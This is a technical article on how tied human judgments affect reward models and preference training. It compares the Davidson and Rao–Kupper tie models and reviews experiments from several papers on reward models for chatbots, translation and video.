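Asking the same person again can help separate weak preferences from guesses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, but only 17 times out of 29 when they had first called the winner "slightly better". Guessing could easily produce 17 out of 29, although some of the changes may have been to "about the same". A slight preference that disappears within three days is probably closer to a tie than to a win. Repetition is less useful for interpreting ties. A tie that recurs is better evidence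 of equal quality than one that doesn't, but someone comparing two proofs who can't follow either will declare a tie both times.

Developers can also screen the annotators. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using identical samples to find people who avoid the "no preference" option, then removing their answers. This would discard much of the data if most people avoid that option. In the potato chip experiments, it would have removed about 70% of the panel, including many people whose preferences between different products may have been sound.

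The most direct remedy is to ask people why they declared a tie. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could add notes explaining their choices, but free text takes time to write and more time to sort. A short list of reasons, such as "no real difference", "different strengths" and "I can't judge this", would be quicker, and the form could show it only after a tie. At the median tie rate of 11.4%, that would add a question to about one in nine comparisons.

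## Whether dropping ties distorts the learned reward

A reward model trained only on pairs with a declared winner could learn reward gaps that are right, too wide or in the wrong proportions, even if people declare ties only when two responses are nearly equal in value. Which of these happens depends on how people choose between naming a winner and declaring a tie, and Davidson's model and the Rao–Kupper model describe that choice differently.

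Suppose so many people vote on each pair that sampling noise is negligible. Bradley–Terry training then fits a pair best when the reward gap between A and B equals the log of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins, counting only the votes the developer kept. Any difference between this log ratio and the true gap Δ is distortion.

### The gap learned from clear votes

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties does not bias the learned reward. A wins e^Δ times as often as B, however common ties are. Removing the ties doesn't change that ratio, so the learned reward gap is log(e^Δ) = Δ.

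Dropping ties does make the estimated reward gap less precise, but only where the responses differ in quality. Suppose equally good responses tie half the time and the developer knows the tie parameter ν. When two responses are equally good, dropping ties loses no information about the gap, because a tie there doesn't indicate which response is better. Dropping ties loses 11% of the information at a true gap of 1, 35% at 2, and 73% at 4. At a gap of 4, people pick the worse response only 1.4% of the time but declare a tie 21% of the time, so the ties are the main evidence that the gap isn't even wider.

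The Rao–Kupper model gives a different answer. Its win probabilities are e^Δ/(e^Δ + ν) for A and 1/(1 + νe^Δ) for B. Dividing one by the other and taking the log gives

learned gap = Δ + log[(1 + νe^Δ) / (e^Δ + ν)].

The extra term is zero when the responses are equal. Otherwise it widens the gap, because the threshold turns a larger share of the worse response's wins into ties. The increase is at most log ν, and with ν = 3 and Δ = 1 it is log(9.15/5.72), or about 0.47.

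Counting a tie as half a win for each response distorts the reward in the opposite direction, and so does forcing a choice if undecided people choose at random. The table compares the treatments when equally good responses tie half the time, which means ν is 1 in the Davidson model and 3 in the Rao–Kupper model.

| True gap | Dropping, Davidson | Dropping, Rao–Kupper | Half-wins or coin flips, Davidson | Half-wins or coin flips, Rao–Kupper |
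|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 5.05 | 2.00 | 3.51 |

Forced choice distorts the learned reward much less if undecided people follow a faint leaning instead of flipping a coin. In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge with no tie option would go by the sign of the perceived difference, and A would win with probability σ(Δ). In Davidson's model, the odds of A over B stay at e^Δ when the tie option is removed, by the choice axiom. The learned gap is exactly Δ in both models.

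A tie rate of one half is also high. For small gaps, each treatment multiplies the true gap by a factor that depends on t, the share of equally good pairs labeled as ties.

| Treatment | Davidson | Rao–Kupper | Factors at t = 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | 1 | 1 + t | 1 and 1.21 |
| Half-wins or coin flips | 1 − t | 1 − t² | 0.79 and 0.96 |

The 21% is the median tie rate that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found for closely matched chatbots. Equally good responses may tie more than 21% of the time, because closely matched chatbots still write answers of unequal quality. If 21% is roughly right, counting ties as half-wins causes almost no error under the Rao–Kupper model, and dropping them causes more.

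*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also recalculated the margins between chatbots with ties dropped and with ties counted as half-votes. It calls the results without ties optimistic because half-votes gave smaller margins. But half-votes always give smaller margins, whichever model is true, so the comparison can't show which treatment is closer to the truth.

### Gaps in the wrong proportions

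Under Rao–Kupper, dropping ties stretches some reward gaps more than others. A uniform stretch would do little harm, since a developer could raise β by the same factor and train the same language model.

Suppose A is one point better than B, B is one point better than C, and the tie parameter ν is 3. Fitting scores to only the clear votes for each pair places A 1.47 points above B and B 1.47 above C, which implies that A is 2.94 above C. But the clear votes between A and C give a gap of 2.80. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so the learned reward depends on which pairs people compared.

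| Pairs compared | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | 1.47 | 1.47 | 2.94 |
| A with B, A with C | 1.47 | 1.33 | 2.80 |
| All three, equally often | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.88 |
| True gap | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, dropping ties makes two equal steps in quality unequal in the learned reward. Small gaps grow by half and large ones by a fixed amount, so a chain of close comparisons gives a larger total gap than one direct comparison between its endpoints.

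Dropping ties can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose D is 2.1 points better than C and people compare D only with C. Its learned lead over C is 2.93. A is 2 points better than C, but if its learned lead comes from comparing A with B and B with C, that lead is 2.94 and A ranks above D. The error is tiny and occurs only with an unlucky set of comparisons. Counting ties as half-wins avoids it when people compare every pair equally often and ν is the same throughout, because the better of two responses then has the higher expected score against every opponent.

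### The theorem of Liu, Ge and Zhu

In the best-known analysis of this problem, Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper model. They imagine a company that first lets annotators declare ties, then makes them name a winner for each tied pair. Their key assumption is that annotators are equally likely to choose either response in a tied pair. The company then trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on all the pairs.

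A's share of the labels is its probability of winning plus half the probability of a tie. Setting σ(learned gap) equal to that share and solving gives their main theorem:

learned gap = Δ + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−Δ))].

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the learned gap is too small. The shrinkage is never more than

log[(1 + ν²) / (2ν)],

which is 0.22 when ν is 2, 0.51 when it is 3 and 0.96 when it is 5.

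The theorem is correct, but it applies to coin-flip answers and to the half-win rule, which has the same effect on average. It does not cover dropped ties, for which the same model predicts reward gaps that are too wide.

Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that the bias is large in practice because ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF gave 83.6% of pairs an average gap between −0.6 and 2.94. With ν = 5, the theorem implies that gaps in that range shrink by 29% to 44%. But ν = 5 also means that equally good responses tie two thirds of the time. At ν = 1.5, close to the value for the typewriter ribbons, gaps shrink by at most 4%, and never by more than 0.08 points. Dropping ties at the same ν could widen a gap by up to 0.41 points.

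The imagined follow-up question, which asks people who declared a tie to choose anyway, would also be a good test of how ties arise. Suppose response A's true reward is 1 higher than response B's, and equally good responses tie half the time. Davidson's model with the choice axiom predicts that people who first declared a tie would choose A over B by 2.7 to 1, the same odds as among the clear votes. Rao–Kupper predicts 1.6 to 1, compared with 4.4 to 1 among the clear votes. If people flip a coin when made to choose, the tied votes would split evenly.

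### Their experiments

Liu, Ge and Zhu first ran a simulation with a randomly generated true reward. They drew labels from the Rao–Kupper model and trained two copies of the same neural network, one with a tie-aware likelihood and one with Bradley–Terry. For the Bradley–Terry network, they assigned random winners to the tied pairs. The tie-aware network's gaps were closer to the true gaps by an average of 0.021 at ν = 2, 0.024 at ν = 5 and 0.035 at ν = 10. These improvements are small compared with the theorem's limits of 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62. The tie-aware network also had an advantage in this test because its likelihood had the same form as the model that generated the labels.

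They then proposed a correction for datasets that contain no ties. At each training step, it treats the model's current gap as a shrunken one, solves the theorem's equation for the true gap, and puts that larger gap into the Bradley–Terry loss. As printed, the correction shrinks the learned gap further, because training settles when the gap inside the loss matches the labels, and the model can now reach that point with a smaller gap of its own. With ν = 3 and a true gap of 1, ordinary training learns 0.77 and the corrected version learns 0.58. To recover the true gap, the loss would have to contain the shrunken gap. The paper likens its method to a margin loss, but a margin reduces the gap inside the loss.

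The correction still improved results. On HH-RLHF, a 160-million-parameter model trained by DPO picked the preferred response in 53.3% of test pairs without the correction and 60.4% with it, at ν = 5. A corrected 2.8-billion-parameter model beat its uncorrected counterpart in 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 70B and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2 72B, excluding ties and comparisons the judge refused to make. Neither accuracy nor win rate measures the size of a gap, so these gains don't show that the method restored the true gaps. For small gaps, the correction as printed, with ν = 5, is the same as raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.18, which may account for some of the improvement.

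In the last experiment, the tie labels came from the same two language models, not from people. Of the more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, Llama labelled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). Liu, Ge and Zhu then compared ordinary DPO with a Rao–Kupper version on mixtures with different shares of these ties. The Rao–Kupper version's win rate rose with the share of ties. With Llama's labels and Qwen as the judge, it was above 50% whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. With Qwen's labels and Llama as the judge, the Rao–Kupper version did slightly worse, perhaps because Qwen had labelled too many pairs as ties.

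The paper's strongest result came from training on ties alone, where the Rao–Kupper version won well over half the time. This is weaker evidence for keeping ties than it seems. DPO starts with every reward gap at zero, where a tie produces no gradient, so training only on ties leaves the language model unchanged. The Rao–Kupper version was therefore still the starting model, and it beat a model trained on winners that annotators had picked from nearly equal pairs. This is a reason to distrust those labels, but dropping the pairs would have avoided them just as well.

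Liu, Ge and Zhu acknowledge the lack of human ties as the main limitation of their work.

### When most people don't care

So far every voter has had the same true gap in mind. When people differ, dropping ties also changes whose opinions the scores represent.

Suppose 100 people compare two responses. Ninety see no difference, eight prefer A and two prefer B. Dropping the ties leaves A ahead 8 to 2, so the learned reward gap is log 4, or 1.39. A pair on which 80 people prefer A and 20 prefer B gives the same gap. The half-win rule, which counts each tie as half a win for each response, scores the first pair 53 to 47, for a gap of 0.12, and still gives the second a gap of 1.39. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum on the first pair would multiply the odds of A over B by about a million if ties are dropped and by 3.3 if they count as half-wins.

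Favouring A on this pair alone is reasonable under either rule, since it pleases eight people, disappoints two and makes no difference to the rest. A problem arises when a reward model has to trade one feature against another. Suppose the eight-to-two preference is for ending an answer with an emoji, while 70 of the 100 people want a worked example and 30 don't. A worked example then adds log(70/30), or 0.85, to the reward. Response X has only the emoji, and response Y has only the worked example.

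If the reward model adds up the values of the features, dropping ties puts X ahead by 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, while counting each tie as half a win puts Y ahead by 0.73. At least 62 of the 100 people would prefer Y, because only eight of the 70 who want an example could care more about the emoji. Dropping ties therefore ranks X and Y in the wrong order, even though it got the order right on both original comparisons.

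Dropping is easier to defend if the ninety couldn't judge the responses, as in the earlier example of 94 draws.

### Tie rates that vary

The distortion is also uneven when some prompts or annotators produce more ties than others. In an earlier example, the annotators who judged mathematics never tied, while those who judged poems tied on two thirds of equal pairs. The true gap was 1 in both subjects.

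| Treatment | Mathematics | Poems, Davidson | Poems, Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Half-wins | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

If Davidson's model is right, only dropping ties, and not counting them as half-wins, keeps rewards comparable across subjects. If Rao–Kupper is right, dropping ties makes reinforcement learning optimize the reward too strongly on poems, as though β had fallen from 0.1 to 0.06 for those prompts. Half-wins and the tie-aware likelihood with one shared ν both make it optimize too weakly.

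Choosing the best of several responses is safer because it only compares responses to the same prompt, and stretching all the gaps between their rewards by the same factor doesn't change how they rank.

Distortion from differences between annotators on the same prompt is harder to avoid, especially if those who rarely declare ties have different tastes from the rest. Suppose 50 annotators never tie, and prefer the longer of two answers by 33 to 17. Another 50 declare 30 ties and otherwise prefer the shorter answer by 14 to 6. If the undecided lean the same way as the rest of their group, 52 of the 100 annotators favour the shorter answer. Dropping ties reverses the order, leaving 39 votes for the longer answer and 31 for the shorter. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer also reverses it, but by a smaller margin, 54 to 46. Weighting each annotator's clear votes to make up for the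 missing ones would fix this case, but it assumes that people's leanings on ties match their clear votes.

A developer can also let ν depend on the prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to predict how 130 chatbots would compare on a given prompt. One version uses the Rao–Kupper model and outputs ν for each prompt along with the chatbots' scores. A prompt with many ties can then have a high ν without forcing the chatbots' scores closer together. This is easier for a leaderboard than for a reward model, because the same 130 chatbots recur across all the prompts.

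Frick and colleagues also built a version for the "both are bad" button. It adds an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of zero and gives the button a probability of 1/(1 + λ_A + λ_B), where λ is e raised to a chatbot's score, so "both are bad" is likely only when both chatbots score low. In this model, the effect of dropping ties depends on the chatbots' absolute quality. With ν = 3, removing both kinds of tie turns a true gap of 1 into 1.46 when the scores are 3 and 2, but only 1.23 when they are −1 and −2. If people judge responses this way, dropping ties would exaggerate differences more between good answers than between bad ones.

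### Tests on human ties

The largest test of whether one tie parameter is enough used chatbot votes. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.37 million votes on 129 chatbots, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. With a single tie parameter ν, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models had errors above 10% on ties. Letting ν vary between pairs of chatbots, with log ν built from a contribution by each chatbot in the pair, cut the errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude.

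The improvement is smaller by other measures. For Rao–Kupper, the average loss per vote fell from 1.0095 to 1.0050 while the number of parameters rose from 130 to 2,709. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of the models, including Bradley–Terry with ties counted as half-wins and with ties dropped, and found that the rankings were highly correlated. The top chatbots kept their places, while the weaker ones moved more. Tie rates therefore vary in a way that would distort the gaps between chatbots' scores, but the order mostly stays the same when each chatbot has thousands of votes, far more than a reward model has for each response.

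There is less evidence on reward models themselves. Afsharrad and colleagues used human grades from HelpSteer2 to test whether the gaps between reward scores had the right relative sizes. They trained reward models with the hand-set losses for graded preferences, froze them, and then fitted thresholds to turn each gap into one of seven grades, which corrects for any uniform stretching of the gaps. On 448 held-out pairs, the best of these models predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time, compared with 29.7% for a model that learned its scores and thresholds together.

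That is weak evidence of badly proportioned gaps, because two of the three refitted models predicted the correct grade less than one time in seven. Always guessing the most common of the seven grades would have been more accurate. The thresholds evidently didn't carry over from the training pairs to new ones, possibly because the models had overfitted in eight passes through the data. The ties in HelpSteer2 are also averages of opposing votes, so this isn't a clean test of dropping recorded ties.

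*EditReward* (2025), a paper on image editing, looks for human ties in which each image is better in a different respect, then enters each such pair twice in the training data with opposite winners. It reports smoother training and more consistent gains. However, if both labels apply to the same overall score, their combined loss is the half-win loss counted twice, which shrinks the gap between the two images' scores more than a single half-win label would.

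*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of dropping ties. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of generated videos on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt, and could choose a tie on each. The team trained one reward model with Bradley–Terry and another with the Rao–Kupper likelihood under identical settings. They fixed ν at 5, as *Reward Lightning* later did for the same kind of data.

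The team tested both models on a benchmark with 26,500 human comparisons. Clear-pair accuracy measures only whether the model orders two videos correctly. Accuracy with ties also requires the model to predict ties, which it does when the gap between the two videos' predicted rewards is below a cutoff. The evaluation uses the cutoff that gives each model its best result, so multiplying every gap by the same factor would not change the score.

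| Quality judged | Clear pairs, Bradley–Terry | Clear pairs, Rao–Kupper | With ties, Bradley–Terry | With ties, Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 77.1% | 76.3% | 52.3% | 60.5% |
| Motion quality | 73.5% | 72.4% | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Match to the prompt | 71.6% | 72.1% | 53.1% | 53.6% |

Leaving ties out of the likelihood barely affected the order of clear pairs, but it made the relative sizes of the score gaps less informative for visual and motion quality. On motion, the Bradley–Terry model was hardly better than random scores, which reached 59.1%. Random scores presumably did that well because about 59% of the pairs were ties, and with a wide enough cutoff every pair counts as a tie.

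The results fit the Rao–Kupper account, in which dropping ties preserves order but distorts proportions, but they don't establish it. The tie-aware model had extra training pairs as well as a different likelihood, and it would have learned something about near-equal videos from those pairs even if Davidson's model were correct. Training a third model on the same pairs, with ties counted as half-wins, would show how much of the gain came from the extra data.

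## What reward models predict for pairs that people find equal

Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between two responses' scores predicts how people will choose between them. A gap of 3 means that 95% of people will pick the higher-scored response, and a gap of zero means that they will split evenly. A well-calibrated model should therefore give nearly equal scores to two responses that people find equal. Most tests of reward models can't measure this, because one response in every pair is labeled as better.

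### Calibration with three outcomes

Researchers usually check calibration by grouping pairs according to the model's confidence. Among pairs where the model gives the higher-scored response a 90% chance of winning, that response should win about 90% of the time. Averaging the gap between predicted and actual rates over all groups gives the expected calibration error.

How often people prefer the higher-scored response depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a reward model predicts a 90% chance that people will prefer the higher-scored response in each of 100 pairs. People prefer that response in 60 pairs, prefer the lower-scored one in 10, and declare ties in 30. If ties are excluded, the higher-scored response wins 86% of the time, and the model looks nearly calibrated. If each tie counts as half a win, the rate is 75%, and the model is 15 points too confident.

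The right figure to compare with σ(Δ) depends on what σ(Δ) is meant to predict. In Davidson's model, it predicts the split among people who have a preference, so the fair comparison is 86%. If it should predict forced choices, and undecided people choose at random, the fair comparison is 75%. A tie-aware model avoids this problem by giving separate probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie, each of which a developer can check against the votes. For an ordinary reward model, the developer can fit a tie parameter on held-out votes, then run the same check.

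For tied pairs, the useful measure is how widely the reward gaps spread around zero. The average gap is a poor measure because positive and negative gaps cancel. If a model gives one tied pair a gap of 5 and another a gap of −5, the average is zero, even though the model gives one response a 99% chance of winning in each pair.

In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) propose a cruder measure of how well a metric scores machine translations. It is the share of all pairs of translations on which the metric agrees with human experts, including pairs that both score as equal. In their example, experts give six translations scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets only 9 right because it breaks the experts' six ties. Three older measures that an annual translation workshop had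 used give the second metric a perfect score.

Metrics with continuous scores almost never produce an exact tie. Two leading metrics in the study gave both translations the same score in 0.1% to 1.3% of pairs, while the experts did so in 42% to 53%, mostly because neither translation had errors. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add "tie calibration", which treats score gaps below a best-fitting cutoff as ties, as in the video benchmark of Liu and colleagues.

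This step tests whether pairs that people find equal get smaller gaps than unequal ones. Despite its name, it doesn't test calibration in the usual sense, because enlarging all the gaps by the same factor leaves the result unchanged. A developer who trains with a KL penalty also needs to know how large the gaps are.

### Why good ranking isn't enough

A reward model can order clear pairs almost perfectly and still predict a strong preference between equal responses. For example, a model's estimate of the difference between two responses might typically be off by 2 points, while the clear pairs in its training data differ by 10. It would order nearly all of those pairs correctly. When two responses are equal, any gap it predicts is error. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of equal pairs would get a gap of more than 2 points, which means a predicted probability above 88% that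 one response is preferred.

Training on clear pairs doesn't correct the score gaps that a reward model predicts between responses people find equal. Doubling every score lowers the loss on pairs with an undisputed winner, but it also doubles those gaps. Close pairs with conflicting labels would limit this growth, but pipelines that keep only the best and worst of several samples remove such pairs.

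On held-out pairs, Liu and colleagues' Bradley–Terry video reward model separated winners from losers well but also gave sizeable score gaps to many pairs that annotators had called ties. Their Rao–Kupper model gave most tied pairs a gap close to zero and kept wide gaps for clear wins.

### Ties between translations

Chen and colleagues measured the same effect in language models trained by DPO. They had BLOOMZ-mt-7b, an open multilingual model, write 32 translations of each sentence in a Chinese–English test set. BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored each translation against a human reference. For each sentence, the highest- and lowest-scoring translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. The team did the same on a smaller scale for French–English.

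They also trained Pythia-2.8B, another open model, to summarise Reddit posts. Every pair in that dataset had a recorded winner, so they first trained a model on the whole dataset with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each post as a tie.

Their two new methods put the tie-aware likelihoods into DPO. DPO-RK uses the Rao–Kupper model and DPO-D uses Davidson's.

| Method | Loss on a clear pair | Loss on a tied pair |
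|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(Δ) | The same, for the nominal winner |
| DPO-RK | −log σ(Δ − log ν) | −log σ(Δ − log ν) − log σ(−Δ − log ν) − log(ν² − 1) |
| DPO-D | log(1 + e^(−Δ) + 2νe^(−Δ/2)) | log(1 + e^(−Δ) + 2νe^(−Δ/2)) + Δ/2 − log(2ν) |

The team set ν to 3 for DPO-RK and 1 for DPO-D. With these values, both losses on a tied pair are lowest, at 0.69, when the two responses have equal scores. When the scores differ by 10, the loss is 9.0 for DPO-RK and 4.3 for DPO-D. Ordinary DPO has a loss of almost zero at the same difference if the response labelled the winner has the higher score.

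The team compared task performance at different values of the KL divergence from the starting model. For ordinary DPO, adding the tied pairs lowered performance at nearly every KL value, and the best model in all three tasks was trained on clear pairs alone. Adding the same tied pairs did not cause that drop for DPO-RK and DPO-D, which performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs while staying closer to the starting model.

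Chen and colleagues explain the lower KL divergence with a formula for the ideal DPO model. If people split evenly between two responses, the ideal model keeps the starting model's odds between them. Each tie therefore keeps part of the model's behaviour unchanged. The effect was stronger in translation, where half the pairs were ties, than in summarisation.

### Gaps on held-out ties

The team then built 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs from another set of Chinese–English sentences. They measured the gap each trained model gave each pair, then used the tie-aware formulas to label the pair a win or a tie, whichever was more probable. The table gives the results at β = 0.1, using the Davidson formula for DPO-D and the Rao–Kupper formula for the others.

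| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gap, tied pairs | Clear pairs labelled correctly | Tied pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, with tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, with tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO-D, with tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

At this β, a gap of one standard deviation, 13.2, means that training changed the relative odds of two equally good translations by a factor of about 10⁵⁷.

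A minority of extreme pairs must account for much of that figure, because a third of the tied pairs had small gaps. The labelling results describe a typical pair better. With ν = 3, the Rao–Kupper formula labels a pair a tie when the gap is within 0.85 of zero, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry probability between 30% and 70%. In 67% of tied pairs, the model trained on clear pairs alone fell outside this range, giving one of two equal translations more than a 70% chance of being preferred. The Davidson formula has a wider range, and the model still fell outside it in 54% of tied pairs, giving one translation more than an 80% chance. At β = 1, these shares rose to 87% and 77%.

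Chen and colleagues describe the predictions for tied pairs, from models trained only on clear pairs, as overwhelmingly close to 0 or 1. That seems too strong for β = 0.1, where nearly half of the tied pairs had a predicted probability between 20% and 80%. But the models were still seriously overconfident, and more so at higher β.

Shrinking every gap by the same factor would not have made ties easier to tell from clear wins, because it would not have changed the ratio of the average gap on clear pairs to the standard deviation of the gaps on tied pairs. That ratio was 0.6 for the model trained on clear pairs alone, 2.2 for DPO-RK and 2.3 for DPO-D. It was 0.5 for ordinary DPO with tied pairs, so adding tied pairs with nominal winners made all the gaps smaller without making ties easier to distinguish. At β = 1, the ratios were closer together, at 1.3 for clear pairs alone and 1.8 for DPO-RK.

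This is good evidence that training a model on ties can help it recognise more ties of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about human indifference, because the same BLEURT-based rule produced both the training ties and the held-out ties. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large dataset with ties from human annotators, and suggest that guidelines against ties may make people's recorded choices look more like what the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

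### Why did ordinary DPO get worse?

In each tied pair, the team labeled the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score as the winner, and they also used BLEURT to score the final models' translations. Every label was therefore correct by the test's own metric, so wrong labels can't explain why performance fell.

More likely, the labels were correct but the model learned almost nothing from them. When the team tracked training on the Chinese–English data at β = 0.7, ordinary DPO widened the gaps on clear pairs but barely changed those on tied pairs, although it was training on both. The model apparently found no pattern in why one of two near-identical translations scored higher. Half of the data then pushed it to exaggerate differences it couldn't learn, and the gaps on clear pairs ended up much smaller than they did without the ties.

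If undecided annotators had been forced to choose and had flipped a coin, they would have been right half the time, so their labels would have contained even less information than BLEURT's. The summarisation ties were closer to ordinary forced choice because their winners came from the original dataset, and adding them to DPO training also hurt performance.

The results for DPO-D suggest that the nominal winners caused most of the drop in performance. With ν = 1, DPO-D is nearly the same as ordinary DPO with ties counted as half-wins. The other differences, a halved β and a factor of two in the loss, probably mattered little, because the team compared results over a range of β and used an optimizer that rescales gradients. In effect, replacing each nominal winner with a half-win was enough to restore performance, so a developer may not need to model ties as a third outcome to get most of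 the benefit.

### The TODO experiments

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), short for Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization, makes nearly the same change to DPO with the Rao–Kupper model. It uses UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities, and counts two responses as tied if their overall scores are equal. In one such pair, both answers identify Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave both 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset records one of them as the winner.

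The team built training sets of 20,000 pairs with between 0% and 30% ties, and trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on them. They also trained Mistral on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people marked the ties. The table shows how often each Mistral model picked the winner in held-out pairs. KTO and SimPO are other methods for training directly on preferences.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena votes, no ties | Arena votes, 17% ties |
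|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| KTO | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| SimPO | 77.8% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| TODO | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Adding human ties raised TODO's accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered DPO's by 1.1. The UltraFeedback test had only 1,500 pairs, so chance can shift each of those figures by about a point, and most of the differences between methods are too small to rely on. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, were similarly close. With 20% ties from UltraFeedback, TODO scored 5.96 and DPO 5.55, but without ties DPO scored slightly higher, at 5.94 to 5.85. A fifth method, ODPO, which requires a wider gap when one response has a much higher score, reached 5.95 without ties.

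Guo and colleagues also report average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. For Llama 3, TODO scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than DPO at every share of ties. The differences for Mistral were mostly larger but erratic. TODO scored 71.0% to DPO's 66.2% without ties, 71.2% to 70.8% with 20% ties, and 67.4% to 65.6% with 30% ties.

TODO's biggest lead on these tests, almost five points, came on data with no ties. Without ties, the method is DPO with a fixed margin of 0.5, so that lead can't show whether keeping ties helps.

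None of this tests calibration on equal pairs. The UltraFeedback test set contained no ties, and a tie could never have been the model's most probable outcome. That requires ν above 2, and Guo and colleagues set the threshold to 0.5, which gives ν = 1.65. Two responses with equal scores then tie with probability 24%, while each wins with probability 38%. The model's tie probabilities could still have been useful, but nobody compared them with the rate at which people declared ties.

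### A tie-aware reward model for video

*Reward Lightning*, a July 2026 paper from the Chinese company Tencent, applies the Rao–Kupper loss to a larger model. Its reward model judges generated videos in the compressed form that the generator works with, before converting them into pixels. The training data consist of 64,390 pairs:

- 30,000 pairs of videos from the same generator
- 17,390 pairs from different generators
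- 12,000 pairs of a real video and a generated one
- 5,000 pairs of a normal generated video and a blurrier one made in four steps or fewer.

For pairs from the same generator, the team calculated ties from ratings of the individual videos. Five professionals rated each video from 1 to 3 on motion, match to the prompt and visual quality. The team added up the ratings, giving double weight to the first two, and called a pair a tie if the totals differed by no more than one point. A video that is a point better on motion therefore ties with one that is a point better on matching the prompt, if their visual quality ratings are equal. Some ties come from offsetting strengths like these, and they are weak evidence that viewers will find the videos equal.

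In the last two groups, the real or normal video won automatically, so more than a quarter of the data couldn't contain a tie.

The table compares the model with VideoReward, the tie-aware model from Liu and colleagues, and with PRFL, an earlier model that also works on compressed video. GenAI-Bench consists of short clips from older generators.

| Model | Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with ties | The same, clear pairs | GenAI-Bench, with ties | GenAI-Bench, clear pairs |
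|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 61.3% | 73.6% | 49.4% | 72.9% |
| PRFL | 57.6% | 69.2% | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| *Reward Lightning*, Bradley–Terry | 71.9% | 85.9% | 56.4% | 76.7% |
| *Reward Lightning*, Rao–Kupper | 72.2% | 86.6% | 59.9% | 78.4% |

The tie-aware loss contributed very little to the lead on the first benchmark. Replacing Bradley–Terry with Rao–Kupper raised accuracy with ties by 0.3 points there and by 3.5 points on GenAI-Bench. (An appendix table swaps the headings for results with and without ties, so these figures follow the order in the main results.) Even the Bradley–Terry version beat VideoReward, which was trained with ties, by more than 10 points. The new model is much larger and was trained on different data, and either difference could explain the lead.

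Limiting wide score gaps had a much bigger effect. During training, the team tracked the average gap on closely matched pairs and ignored any easy pair, such as a real video against a generated one, once its gap exceeded that average. Without this limit, accuracy with ties fell from 72.2% to 62.2%. The limit keeps the model from pushing the scores of easy pairs ever further apart. It may have left less for the tie-aware loss to correct, which would explain why ties helped less here than in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

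The paper also leaves unclear how the tied pairs entered the final training. It describes a Rao–Kupper objective, but its final loss formula has only Bradley–Terry terms and the limit on gaps. According to the appendix, modelling ties provides "calibrated reward feedback", but the paper reports only accuracy and does not compare predicted probabilities with people's choices.

### Many correct answers

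Equal quality is easier to establish when a question has several correct answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used such questions for Ties, one of the six parts of *RewardBench 2*. Ties has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several correct and several wrong answers. The team wrote them with some help from AI models and checked them by hand.

The score combines two requirements. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

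Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.5 and violet 3.5, and its highest score for a wrong answer is 3.0, for brown. The model meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the lowest correct answer is only 0.5 above brown while the correct answers are spread over 1.5. If its highest score for a wrong answer were 1.0, it would meet both.

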